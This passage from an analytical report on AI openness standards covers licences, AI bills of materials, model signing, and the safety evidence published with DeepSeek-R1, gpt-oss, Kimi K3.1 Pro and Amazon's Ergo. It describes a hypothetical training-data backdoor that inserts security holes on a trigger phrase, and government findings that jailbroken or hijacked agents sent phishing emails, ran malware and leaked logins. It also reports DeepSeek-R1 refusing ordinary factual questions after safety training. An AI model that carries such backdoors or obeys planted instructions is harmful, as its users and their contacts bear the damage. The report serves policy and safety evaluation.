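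However, openness is harder to check than this suggests. An outsider can see that a dataset is available for download but usually can't tell whether the developer trained on anything else. The Definition also requires a detailed description of data that can't be shared, and what counts as detailed is a matter of judgement. In the forum discussion of version 0.0.8, one participant said the requirements were so vague that they would never feel comfortable calling a deep-learning model "open source AI" under them. The project replied that some vagueness was acceptable as long as the intentions were clear. The Open Source Initiative avoids part of the difficulty by approving only legal documents and refusing to certify individual systems, which leaves the harder judgements to whoever applies the Definition.

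Some facts about security and provenance are also as easy to check as a licence. The framework accepts weights in any format compatible with popular software, including formats that can hide malicious code. A rule requiring safetensors or another format that can't run code could be checked without judgement. The same is true of a rule that a fine-tuned model must name its base model, although confirming the name could be difficult. The difficulty of checking therefore can't explain why White and colleagues excluded these subjects entirely.

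The need for checkable requirements is a good argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one against requiring a safety report, so it doesn't fully explain the exclusion of safety. A standard can require developers to publish safety test results without setting a passing mark, and readers can check whether the results are there. The Model Openness Framework already treats benchmark scores this way.

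The "not applicable" answers that IBM's developers gave about bias are a reason to be cautious about requiring safety reports. A rule that checks only whether a report exists would encourage more such answers, and a badge would then certify them. Supporters of a narrow scope can reasonably prefer a badge that doesn't cover safety, provided readers know that it doesn't.

### Whether anyone else covers safety

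One reason to handle safety separately from openness is expertise. The Open Source Initiative has maintained its definition of open-source software since 1998 and knows licences, but neither it nor the volunteers who classify models on the framework's website have a laboratory to test whether a model helps people make weapons. Safety tests also go out of date as models improve and attackers learn, while a definition of open source is useful partly because it stays the same for years. Finally, regulators can require a company to show them confidential results, which a voluntary public standard can't do.

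*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, rejects the separation. It proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks, and that openness should follow from "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". Most of this proposal concerns whether to release a model, which is decided before any question of how to label it. A government could adopt the proposal in full without changing the Open Source AI Definition, which would still describe what a developer had released, while other rules would cover whether the developer should have released it.

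A bigger difficulty is that safety may not be documented elsewhere. The OECD principles describe responsible AI in general terms and give developers no template for reporting test results. White and colleagues mention "alternative methods and means", but the specification of December 2024 drops that phrase and only lists exclusions. Lawmakers have since imposed some safety duties, mainly on the riskiest models and the largest developers. If a small company releases Heron with a Class III badge, there may be no document about its safety, and a reader could not tell this from the badge.

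White and colleagues reply that openness makes outside audits possible, and it does for any model whose weights people can download. But an audit also needs money, computing power and someone who wants to do it. Most models on Hugging Face will never attract auditors the way popular ones do.

The framework could address part of this problem without widening its scope. Developers may already add their own components to the configuration file, with a description and a location, so Heron's developer could list a safety report there. The framework could also add a standard field for safety reports, which developers would have to fill in with a location or "none". This field would be as easy to check as a licence, but it would need an exception to the rule that excludes components without an open licence from the file.

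### What readers may take a badge to mean

White and colleagues acknowledge that their classes ignore how a model behaves and that "bias, safety, and other harms remain a concern". A buyer who sees a badge on a project page probably won't have read that sentence. The highest class, Class I, is named Open Science, and the paper calls it the "gold standard" for completeness and openness. The paper also opens with concerns about the safety of advanced models and presents openness as a core tenet of "responsible AI". A reader could reasonably conclude that a Class I model is safer than one with no class. Class I makes a model easier to investigate, but investigators may find that the model is dangerous.

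*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) traces the problem to the word "open". It argues that people in AI inherited the word from software, along with its good reputation and an assumption that openness brings transparency and collaboration. Some of those benefits don't carry over to AI. A programmer with a laptop can rebuild most open-source programs, but few people can afford to retrain a large model, even with all the code and data. Misuse is also a more central risk for powerful general-purpose models than for ordinary software.

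To see what else openness could mean, Paris and colleagues collected the records of 224,123 articles with "open" or "openness" in their titles, from every field they could find. They used software to group the articles by topic and studied the definitions of 98 concepts, including open surgery, open markets and open education. Some definitions named a property of the open thing, some named actions people can take with it, and some named an effect openness should have.

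Both the Model Openness Framework and the Open Source AI Definition mainly use the second form, because they define openness by what people may do: use, study, modify and share. Paris and colleagues object that most people can't study an AI system however much access they have, and that permission to inspect a model doesn't mean anyone will audit it. They recommend combining all three forms, so that a definition names checkable properties (their example is "being accompanied by a model card"), the actions those properties allow, and the effects it aims for. They argue that a definition requiring an actual audit would give developers a direct incentive to get one.

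The first part of this recommendation is sound, and the framework already partly follows it by listing components. Making effects part of the definition is riskier. Whether outsiders audit Heron depends largely on the outsiders, so two identical releases could get different labels because one attracted more interest. It would be simpler to state the intended effects in the preamble, as the Open Source Initiative did in its early drafts, and limit the conditions to what the developer controls.

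The fear that readers misinterpret badges is plausible, but neither White and colleagues nor Paris and colleagues tested whether they do. If they do, the simplest remedy is to reword the badge. A badge that read "open licence and components; safety not assessed" would give a buyer more information than a class number, though developers might be less keen to display it.

### Uptake so far

Advocates of a narrow scope also expect a short standard to spread more easily than a long one. The forum discussion of version 0.0.8 offers them some support. One participant objected that the Definition was too demanding even without safety, arguing that releasing a program as open source takes little more work than releasing it as proprietary software, whereas an open-source language model would require extra documentation, very large files and careful records of training. Requiring safety tests would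 have added to the objections.

Even so, few well-known models meet the Definition. When volunteers tested it before version 1.0 was released, the models that passed were Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of them from research groups. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, all from companies, failed. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026. Of the 40 that were not closed, none qualified as open-source AI. Half were classed as "open weights" and half as "weights available", a category that may include restrictions on use. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, scored models for openness in December 2025 and gave none full marks.

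A shorter list of requirements is evidently not enough to get companies to release their training data and code. They withhold both for commercial and legal reasons, and leaving safety off the list does not change those reasons.

The framework has had more influence on other standards than the number of badges would suggest. The Open Source Initiative based its checklist of components on the framework, according to the changelog for version 0.0.7 of the Definition. The specification of 17 December 2024 made the rules easier to apply, for instance by letting developers combine the data card with the model card, but it didn't change the list of exclusions.

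Companies have taken up the work on licences more than the rest. The framework had called for separate licences for code, data and documents, which is legally correct but tedious. In 2025 the Linux Foundation and its PyTorch branch launched OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, a single licence for everything in a release. It lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" (Linux Foundation, *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*) and requires them only to keep the licence text and the notices of origin. By November 2025, Osborne was recommending it for weights in place of the earlier open-data licence, in slides hosted by SciLifeLab (2025).

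The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence on 28 May 2026 and announced that NVIDIA would adopt it for future releases of four model families: Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron. Arcee AI, a smaller American developer, announced in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that it would also adopt the licence for its Trinity models. In August the Linux Foundation submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative for approval.

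Fontana told TechTarget there was no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0. Fontana also expected objections to a clause that ends a user's rights if the user sues over patents or copyright in the model. Under that clause, programmers who believe a developer trained on their code without permission would have to choose between suing and using the model.

OpenMDW has a narrower scope than either of the standards it was developed alongside. It sets out what people may do with what a developer publishes, but doesn't require the developer to publish anything in particular. NVIDIA could release only a model's weights under it, with no model card, data card or evaluation results, and still comply fully. Adopting OpenMDW has made companies' terms much clearer, but it doesn't commit them to documenting their models.

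## Bills of materials and signatures: records of where a model came from

The Model Openness Framework covers a model's ancestry in only one field, which is for the base model. Software security specialists have developed much more detailed ancestry records, based on a document they already used for ordinary programs.

### Ingredient lists for software

Most programs contain components that other people wrote, and those components often contain others. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists them all. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes it as a nested inventory that helps organisations identify vulnerabilities.

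Suppose a hospital's appointment system uses a web framework that relies on a library for reading image files. If someone discovers a flaw in the library, the hospital can search its software bills of materials (SBOMs) for the library's name and version and learn within minutes that its system is affected. Without SBOMs, staff would have to ask every supplier, and some suppliers wouldn't know. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in July 2026 with agencies from other countries, sets the current baseline for what an SBOM should contain.

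CISA has held since 2023 that AI models and the data they depend on also belong in software bills of materials (SBOMs), according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. A model has ingredients that ordinary software lacks, mainly training datasets and the earlier models it derives from.

### The fields in SPDX and CycloneDX

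Most software bills of materials use one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both now cover AI models. Version 3.0.1 of SPDX (2024) can describe models and datasets, along with their suppliers, licences, provenance and integrity. A record for Heron 2.1, the imaginary language model, could link it to Heron 2.0 and to the 60,000 court judgments in its training data.

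Both formats also have fields that go beyond provenance:

| Format | Field | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | Limitation | Free text on the model's limits |
| SPDX | Safety risk assessment | A risk category |
| SPDX | Standard compliance | Standards the model meets |
| SPDX | Energy consumption | Energy the model uses |
| CycloneDX | Technical limitations | Known limits, such as kinds of data the model handles badly |
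| CycloneDX | Performance trade-offs | Known trade-offs in accuracy or performance |
| CycloneDX | Ethical considerations | Ethical or environmental risks |
| CycloneDX | Fairness assessments | Harms and benefits for groups at risk of disadvantage |

The CycloneDX fields resemble the model cards of Mitchell and colleagues because OWASP adapted them from the TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, a program for producing such cards. The fairness questions in version 1.5, which AppThreat's *cdx_15.ModelCard_ModelCardConsiderations* reproduces, concern how the model affects groups "at risk of being systematically disadvantaged".

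All eight fields are optional. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a guide to the fields, gives the limitation field a minimum count of zero. SPDX's *AI* page sets only two conformance rules of its own, both about licences. Each model must have one declared licence, which the developer states, and one concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. CycloneDX is slightly stricter. Its specification, as worded in the documentation for the software library SBoM, states that a model card "SHOULD be specified" for any machine-learning model. This is only a recommendation, so a file without a card is still valid.

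The safety field in SPDX is also easy to misread. According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page, its categories come from an EU method for assessing general product safety and differ from those in the EU's AI Act. A developer could put Heron in a low category without attaching any test results, and a buyer might mistake this for a classification under the Act.

Ecma International publishes CycloneDX as a standard. ISO has a draft international standard based on SPDX, and the draft includes a section on conformance to the AI profile.

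### Signing a model

A bill of materials can identify the right file, but users also need to check that they have downloaded that file. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, which works with models of any format or size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work.

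The process has three steps:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash of every file in the release. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method it is 64 characters long however large the file is. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes, then signs the whole list with the developer's private key. Only someone with that key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In OpenSSF's format, one signature can cover weights, configuration files and datasets together.
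3. After downloading the model, the user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the expected developer signed the list.

Developers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains that Sigstore records each signing in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Developers who watch the log can spot signatures that others have made in their name.

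Suppose an attacker breaks into the account people download Heron from and replaces the weights with a version that adds security holes to the code it writes. The hash of the real weights begins with 7c1e, but the hash of the replacement begins with 04b9, so the user's software rejects the file. If the attacker edits the list to show the new hash, the developer's signature no longer matches the list. The attacker could sign the edited list with another key, but the check would still fail because the user's software accepts only a signature from Heron's developer.

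This last protection works only if the user knows who should have signed the model. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore requires the signer's identity. Someone who downloads Heron from a lookalike account and accepts any valid signature gets no protection.

A correctly signed model can also be dangerous. Suppose the attacker leaves the download page alone and plants documents on websites that Heron's developer later uses for training. Heron learns to add the same security holes whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The developer doesn't notice and signs the model. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, so verification succeeds. It also succeeds for the Heron that wrote working malware in 11 of 400 attempts without any attacker's interference. The signature shows that users have the model the developer released, including any faults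 it had.

### Compressed copies

A developer's signature also doesn't cover the quantized copies that people often run on their own computers, because quantization changes the file by storing each weight less precisely to save space. Somebody other than the developer usually makes these copies and can sign them, but that signature doesn't show that a copy is faithful to the original.

One way to check that a compressed model came from the original weights is to repeat the compression and see whether the result is identical. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for a popular compressed format, 198 of which contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed for this check. The source material was available for 148, but all 198 lacked details of the software environment, which can affect the result.

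The problem looks fixable. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. People who compress models could record such settings automatically, with little effort.

### How complete the records are

One of the main arguments for bills of materials is that programs can generate them. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how well this works by running a free OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator collected what it could from each model's public page and scored the result out of 100.

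| Part of the record | Points available | Average share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Name, version, description and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |

After deductions for missing important fields, the average score was 54.3. Even this is generous, because the required fields include the file's serial number and the format version, which the generator can fill in without any information about the model. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained more than placeholder text. About 73% of records gave a licence and 39% named a dataset.

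Researchers generated these records, so they don't show how many developers publish a bill of materials themselves. The generator may also have missed some information that developers did publish. For example, no record listed compliance with a standard, but some developers may have reported it.

The study also measured only whether fields were filled in, without checking whether their contents were true. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 records by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the generator's scores correctly. If a developer names the wrong base model, an automatically generated record will repeat the mistake.

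Recording the facts during training would be more reliable. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that produces a signed record of the datasets, software environment and hashes as the model is trained. This reduces the reliance on memory that was a serious problem for the IBM developers who filled in FactSheets. However, the developer has to choose to run the tool, and it can't recover the history of a model that already exists.

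### Guidance from the G7

On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 recommended elements for an AI bill of materials. They cover the bill itself, the whole system, its models and datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. For each model, the group recommends a hash, a licence and a description that includes lineage and known weaknesses. The security elements include defences against manipulation, links to known vulnerabilities, and benchmark results for robustness. None of the 50 elements covers bias tests or whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

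The group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide on its own, which would help people estimate the damage if an attacker took over an AI agent. The group agreed that autonomy was relevant but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with it differently, "including through safety requirements". The Model Openness Framework excluded safety on similar grounds. In both cases, there is a risk that no other document covers the omitted subject.

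Although the title calls these "minimum elements", none of them is mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list can't set a minimum. They also find elements such as "security controls" too open-ended, because companies would describe the same safeguard in ways that software can't compare. They propose a shorter core list for models, mainly names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and lineage. It would cover safety by linking to model cards, evaluation reports and other documents.

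Even the shorter list would be hard to complete for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, although laws such as California's now require some disclosure about data. They recommend marking missing facts as "known unknowns" instead of dropping the fields. This is better because a buyer can then see what to ask about.

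They also suggest that governments could start by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, before a standard format is ready. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires an inventory of software components. The drawback is that customers would have to trust the supplier's answers.

### NIST's separate drafts on documentation and testing

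NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing two "zero drafts", early proposals that it hands to standards bodies for further work. One covers documenting models and datasets, and the other covers testing. The documentation draft, by Amironesei and Dunietz, was open for comment until 16 September 2026. The testing draft was still an outline when NIST updated its project page in mid-August. NIST plans to submit the documentation draft to the US committee for ISO and IEC's work on AI. That committee would have to propose it as an international project, and the international members would have to accept it.

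NIST chose the topics using suggestions from outside experts and companies, then adjusted them to reduce overlap with existing standards projects. This does not explain why documentation and testing are in separate documents.

A possible reason is that the testing draft covers how an organisation should plan and carry out tests, while the documentation draft covers what it should publish. NIST's *Outline* for the testing draft puts specific methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation draft asked reviewers how to fit testing information into the templates, and the current version has an evaluation field that can hold red-teaming results and outside assessments. The Model Openness Framework, by contrast, puts red-teaming out of scope.

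However, even the default version of the template only recommends the field for safety results, and Amironesei and Dunietz make a cryptographic signature optional. Heron's developer could therefore conform to the draft without publishing any safety results or signing the model.

The draft most clearly excludes whole AI systems. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, so a filter that blocks dangerous answers is outside the scope. They explain that system documentation is less mature, with little published work to build a standard on, and that they found no principled way to choose which components to include. These are reasonable grounds for waiting, but many people will only use Heron through a hosted product with filters, and the draft gives Heron's developer little guidance on documenting that product.

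### Tracing known faults

Provenance records become most useful after somebody finds a fault. Suppose a researcher discovers that Heron's 60,000 court judgments include 500 forgeries. If developers everywhere keep good records, a program can find every model trained on that dataset and every model derived from those, directly or indirectly. A law firm using a model three steps down the chain can then get a warning, even if it has never heard of the dataset.

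Missing records quickly make tracing a model's lineage unreliable. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of naming their base model, a program can follow a three-step chain only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). This is a good reason to require lineage even in a short standard, although NIST's default version leaves it optional.

A complete trace gives the law firm a reason to test its model, but doesn't show whether the model is faulty, because later training may have weakened or removed the effect of the forgeries. A faulty model is also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can replace a flawed library with a corrected version. The developer can't simply remove 500 documents from trained weights and may have to train the model again.

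The search can also only trace faults that somebody has already found. Before the researcher's discovery, a perfect bill of materials for Heron would have listed the dataset, its supplier and its hash, but no program could have told from these that some judgments were forged. Nor could a program work out from the bill how often Heron writes malware. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that a bill of materials can't fully capture a system's behaviour and shouldn't be expected to reveal every security problem.

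The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group similarly advises connecting these records to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins. The bulletins contain only faults that people have found and reported, often by testing models, so provenance records can't replace that work. But the records make each discovery more useful, because a fault found in one model can lead to warnings for the users of hundreds of others.

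## DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss: safety evidence for two open-weight releases

Someone has to test a model before anyone can warn its users, and White and colleagues argue that openness lets outsiders do the testing. If outsiders did this reliably, developers of open-weight models would have less need to document safety themselves. Two releases from 2025 suggest how reliable outside testing is. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published almost no safety evidence with its R1 model in January, while OpenAI published a good deal with its two gpt-oss models in August.

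### What DeepSeek released in January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. DeepSeek published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, along with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the accompanying paper, explains the training in unusual detail. DeepSeek rewarded an existing model for correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 worked examples, added 200,000 on writing and other tasks, and trained on all of them. The paper also covers two methods that the team tried and abandoned. DeepSeek withheld the training data.

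The January DeepSeek-R1 paper contains very little evidence about safety. Its results cover 20 benchmarks in English, Chinese, mathematics and programming, none of which measures whether R1 refuses dangerous requests, treats groups of people differently or helps attackers. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless and checked both its reasoning and its final answers for harmful content, but the paper includes no figures on how well this worked.

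The only measured effect of the safety training is a lower score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7%, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model, mainly because it refused to answer some of the questions after the safety training. DeepSeek estimated that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training. A reader could conclude from this that R1 refuses some requests, but not whether it refuses harmful ones.

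### What peer review added

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025 that explains the safety training properly. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, used them to train a second model that scores answers for safety, and rewarded R1 for high scores. It applied these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that too much training of this kind can teach a model to get high scores without giving better answers.

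DeepSeek also added a safety evaluation, which included tests in several languages and with jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, roughly level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better with the filter used on DeepSeek's hosted service. The moderate rating is the relevant one for people who download the weights, because the filter is part of the hosted service.

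Peer review can evidently get a developer to provide safety evidence. But here the process took eight months, and it depends on the developer wanting to publish in a journal. A company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to wait for reviewers.

### What US government testers found

On 30 September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, a May update called R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other government agencies.

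When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

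R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, even though V3.1 was newer and more capable. DeepSeek's users therefore could not assume that the newest version was the safest.

These figures don't contradict DeepSeek's own rating of "moderate", although they look much worse. DeepSeek compared the original R1 with a model from May 2024, whereas CAISI measured different attacks and compared a later version with models released as recently as August 2025. A developer choosing a model in autumn 2025 would have learned more from CAISI's comparison because it included the models available then.

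However, CAISI was not a neutral party. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

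Some of the comparisons deserve caution for this reason. The finding that DeepSeek's models cost more rests on a single American model, which was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance. Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight, and NIST's summary gives a single jailbreaking figure for all four, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is between DeepSeek and its rivals and how much is between open and hosted models. Still, choices like these can't easily explain a difference between 94% and 8%. Anyone can check the results by downloading the same DeepSeek weights and running the public benchmarks, though not the private ones.

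When CAISI published its report, R1 had been available for more than eight months and R1-0528 for four. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI could warn people who had copies and read its report, but neither CAISI nor DeepSeek could take the copies back.

### OpenAI's test of a retrained gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same problem before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals or to cause harm directly, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. Testing the models only as released would therefore understate the danger.

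To simulate an attacker, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, one covering biology and chemistry and the other hacking. The retrained models stayed below the "High" threshold for both areas in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, even though OpenAI has better training tools than most attackers. An internal advisory group reviewed the results. Outside experts commented on the method, and the card lists both the recommendations OpenAI adopted and the ones it rejected.

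OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do in biology with other open models. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

The card also reports more ordinary safety tests, including some in which both models did worse than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model. They made more factual errors and were worse at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Somebody building a customer service product on gpt-oss can learn from these results that the product needs extra safeguards.

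Outside safety testers could seriously underestimate what gpt-oss can do if they use only its lowest reasoning setting. Users can set the model to reason briefly or at length, and OpenAI tested three settings. On a well-known 2025 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4% at the lowest setting and 92.5% at the highest.

OpenAI's evidence has the usual weakness of self-assessment, since the company chose the tests, set the threshold and wanted to release the models. Outsiders can retrain gpt-oss themselves, but they can't repeat OpenAI's test exactly without its private training tools. The result will also become outdated, because it shows what OpenAI's staff could get the model to do in mid-2025, and the weights will remain available as retraining methods improve.

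The comparison with other open models has a different flaw. Each developer could correctly report that its model adds little to what is already available, but many small increases can add up to a large one.

### Four differences between the two cases

| | CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | OpenAI's retraining test of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | A US government body with a mandate to evaluate Chinese models | The developer, with outside experts commenting on the method |
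| When | Published eight months after R1 and four months after R1-0528 | Before release |
| With what access | Weights that anyone can download | The weights and OpenAI's own training tools |
| Could the result stop the release? | No | Yes |

The last row matters most because OpenAI could still have kept the weights private or offered only a hosted version if the retrained gpt-oss had reached the "High" threshold. It had already postponed the release in July for more safety tests. Nobody outside the company can know whether it would have withheld the weights.

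CAISI's findings could still lead a company planning to use R1-0528 as an agent to choose a different model or limit what the agent can do. DeepSeek could also use the findings to train its next model to resist hijacking. But this would not help anyone attacked before these changes were made.

The two tests also measured different risks. OpenAI measured how dangerous a model could become if someone retrained it for misuse, while CAISI measured how easily attackers could manipulate models in their released form. A thorough safety report would cover both. NIST's summary describes no retrained version of R1, and OpenAI's retraining test didn't measure whether a stranger's email could hijack a gpt-oss agent.

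### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo

Open-weight models have become far more capable since then, and the evidence released with them still varies widely. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company said the model was available immediately through its apps and API, and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

Maier's (2026) newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* highlights the announcement's section on hacking. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later training stage. It removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

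Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal by giving the model a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and requiring a working attack. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released version still completes about four in five tasks, which matters more to an attacker. Maier points out that it is also still much better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

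Moonshot justified the release by saying it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro was behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that few people check.

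Outsiders could not verify the comparison at the time because Moonshot had used its own benchmark. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the model did about as well on three new ranges as a hosted Anthropic model from June. No open-weight model had previously reached that level. The four months between June and Moonshot's announcement broadly fit the company's claim to be at least three months behind.

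The outside test supports the developer's claim, but this case also shows a weakness in the principle. Being behind the frontier doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be over time, because the frontier keeps moving. An open model also poses more risk than an equally capable hosted one, because users can strip its safeguards. AISI therefore treats the gap between hosted and open models as the warning time before a capability becomes available without safeguards. In July 2026 it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

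Under Moonshot's schedule, unlike DeepSeek's, outside findings could in principle have changed the decision to release the weights. For up to 11 days, people could use K3.1 Pro through the API while the company could still have held the weights back. But 11 days is very little time for a serious evaluation, and AISI published its results about a month after the weights came out. The arrangement would have been much more useful with a longer gap and with results from named testers due before the weights were released.

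Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December. The announcement compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks for programming, science and office work, and gives its average time and cost per task (14.3 minutes and $1.41 on one internal test). None of the 12 benchmarks is a safety test. The choice of benchmarks shows which results Amazon expected to attract customers, but not whether it tested the model's safety, because companies often publish safety results separately from a launch announcement.

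### What outsiders can check and what they can't

Amazon's table also shows how well outside checking works when somebody has a reason to do it. Moonshot had reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Within six weeks of the announcement, Amazon had run the test itself and got roughly the same score, 63.3%. Companies have a commercial interest in checking their rivals' capability scores. They have less interest in checking safety scores, so that work falls mostly to governments, researchers and non-profits.

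Independent testers have advantages besides having no commercial interest in the model. They can run the same test on many companies' models, as CAISI did, which developers rarely do with safety tests. They can also retest an old model when someone discovers a new kind of attack, long after its developer has lost interest. With open weights, they can keep an exact copy of the model that nobody else can change. These are strong arguments for openness, and a developer's safety report can't provide the same benefits.

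However, some of the most useful evidence depends on things that a developer doesn't release. Moonshot could measure the effect of removing security data only because it also had a version trained with that data. Outsiders have only the released version, so they can measure how well it hacks but not how much the removal changed that. Similarly, anyone can test R1's refusals, but only DeepSeek could say that it had used 106,000 labelled prompts or estimate R1's score without safety training.

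Size is another obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Few university groups could run the full model on their own machines, let alone retrain it to see how dangerous it might become. They can rent access from a hosting company, but then they lose some of the control that makes open weights attractive.

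Anyone can still make smaller checks using the same page. It shows that the weights are in the safetensors format, which guards against hidden code, but the loading instructions turn on a setting that lets separate code from the repository run on the user's computer. A careful reader can notice this in a minute and inspect the code first. The page also shows that the model has its own licence instead of a standard open one.

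Outside testers also choose what to test, and their priorities change. In a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST reports results on nine capability benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Readers cannot tell from these scores whether V4 resists jailbreaks better than R1-0528. A documentation standard could make such comparisons possible by requiring developers to report results from the same few safety tests for every version.

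R1 received a government evaluation because it was famous, but most open-weight releases will likely have only their developer's own safety evidence.

### A US testing framework that leaves out open models

Governments could help with the timing by testing models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the catastrophic risks of AI. The order asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for this testing, focused on cybersecurity.

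The White House framework for testing AI models apparently exempts open-source and open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said it would cover the top hosted products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody could check this against the text, because the White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

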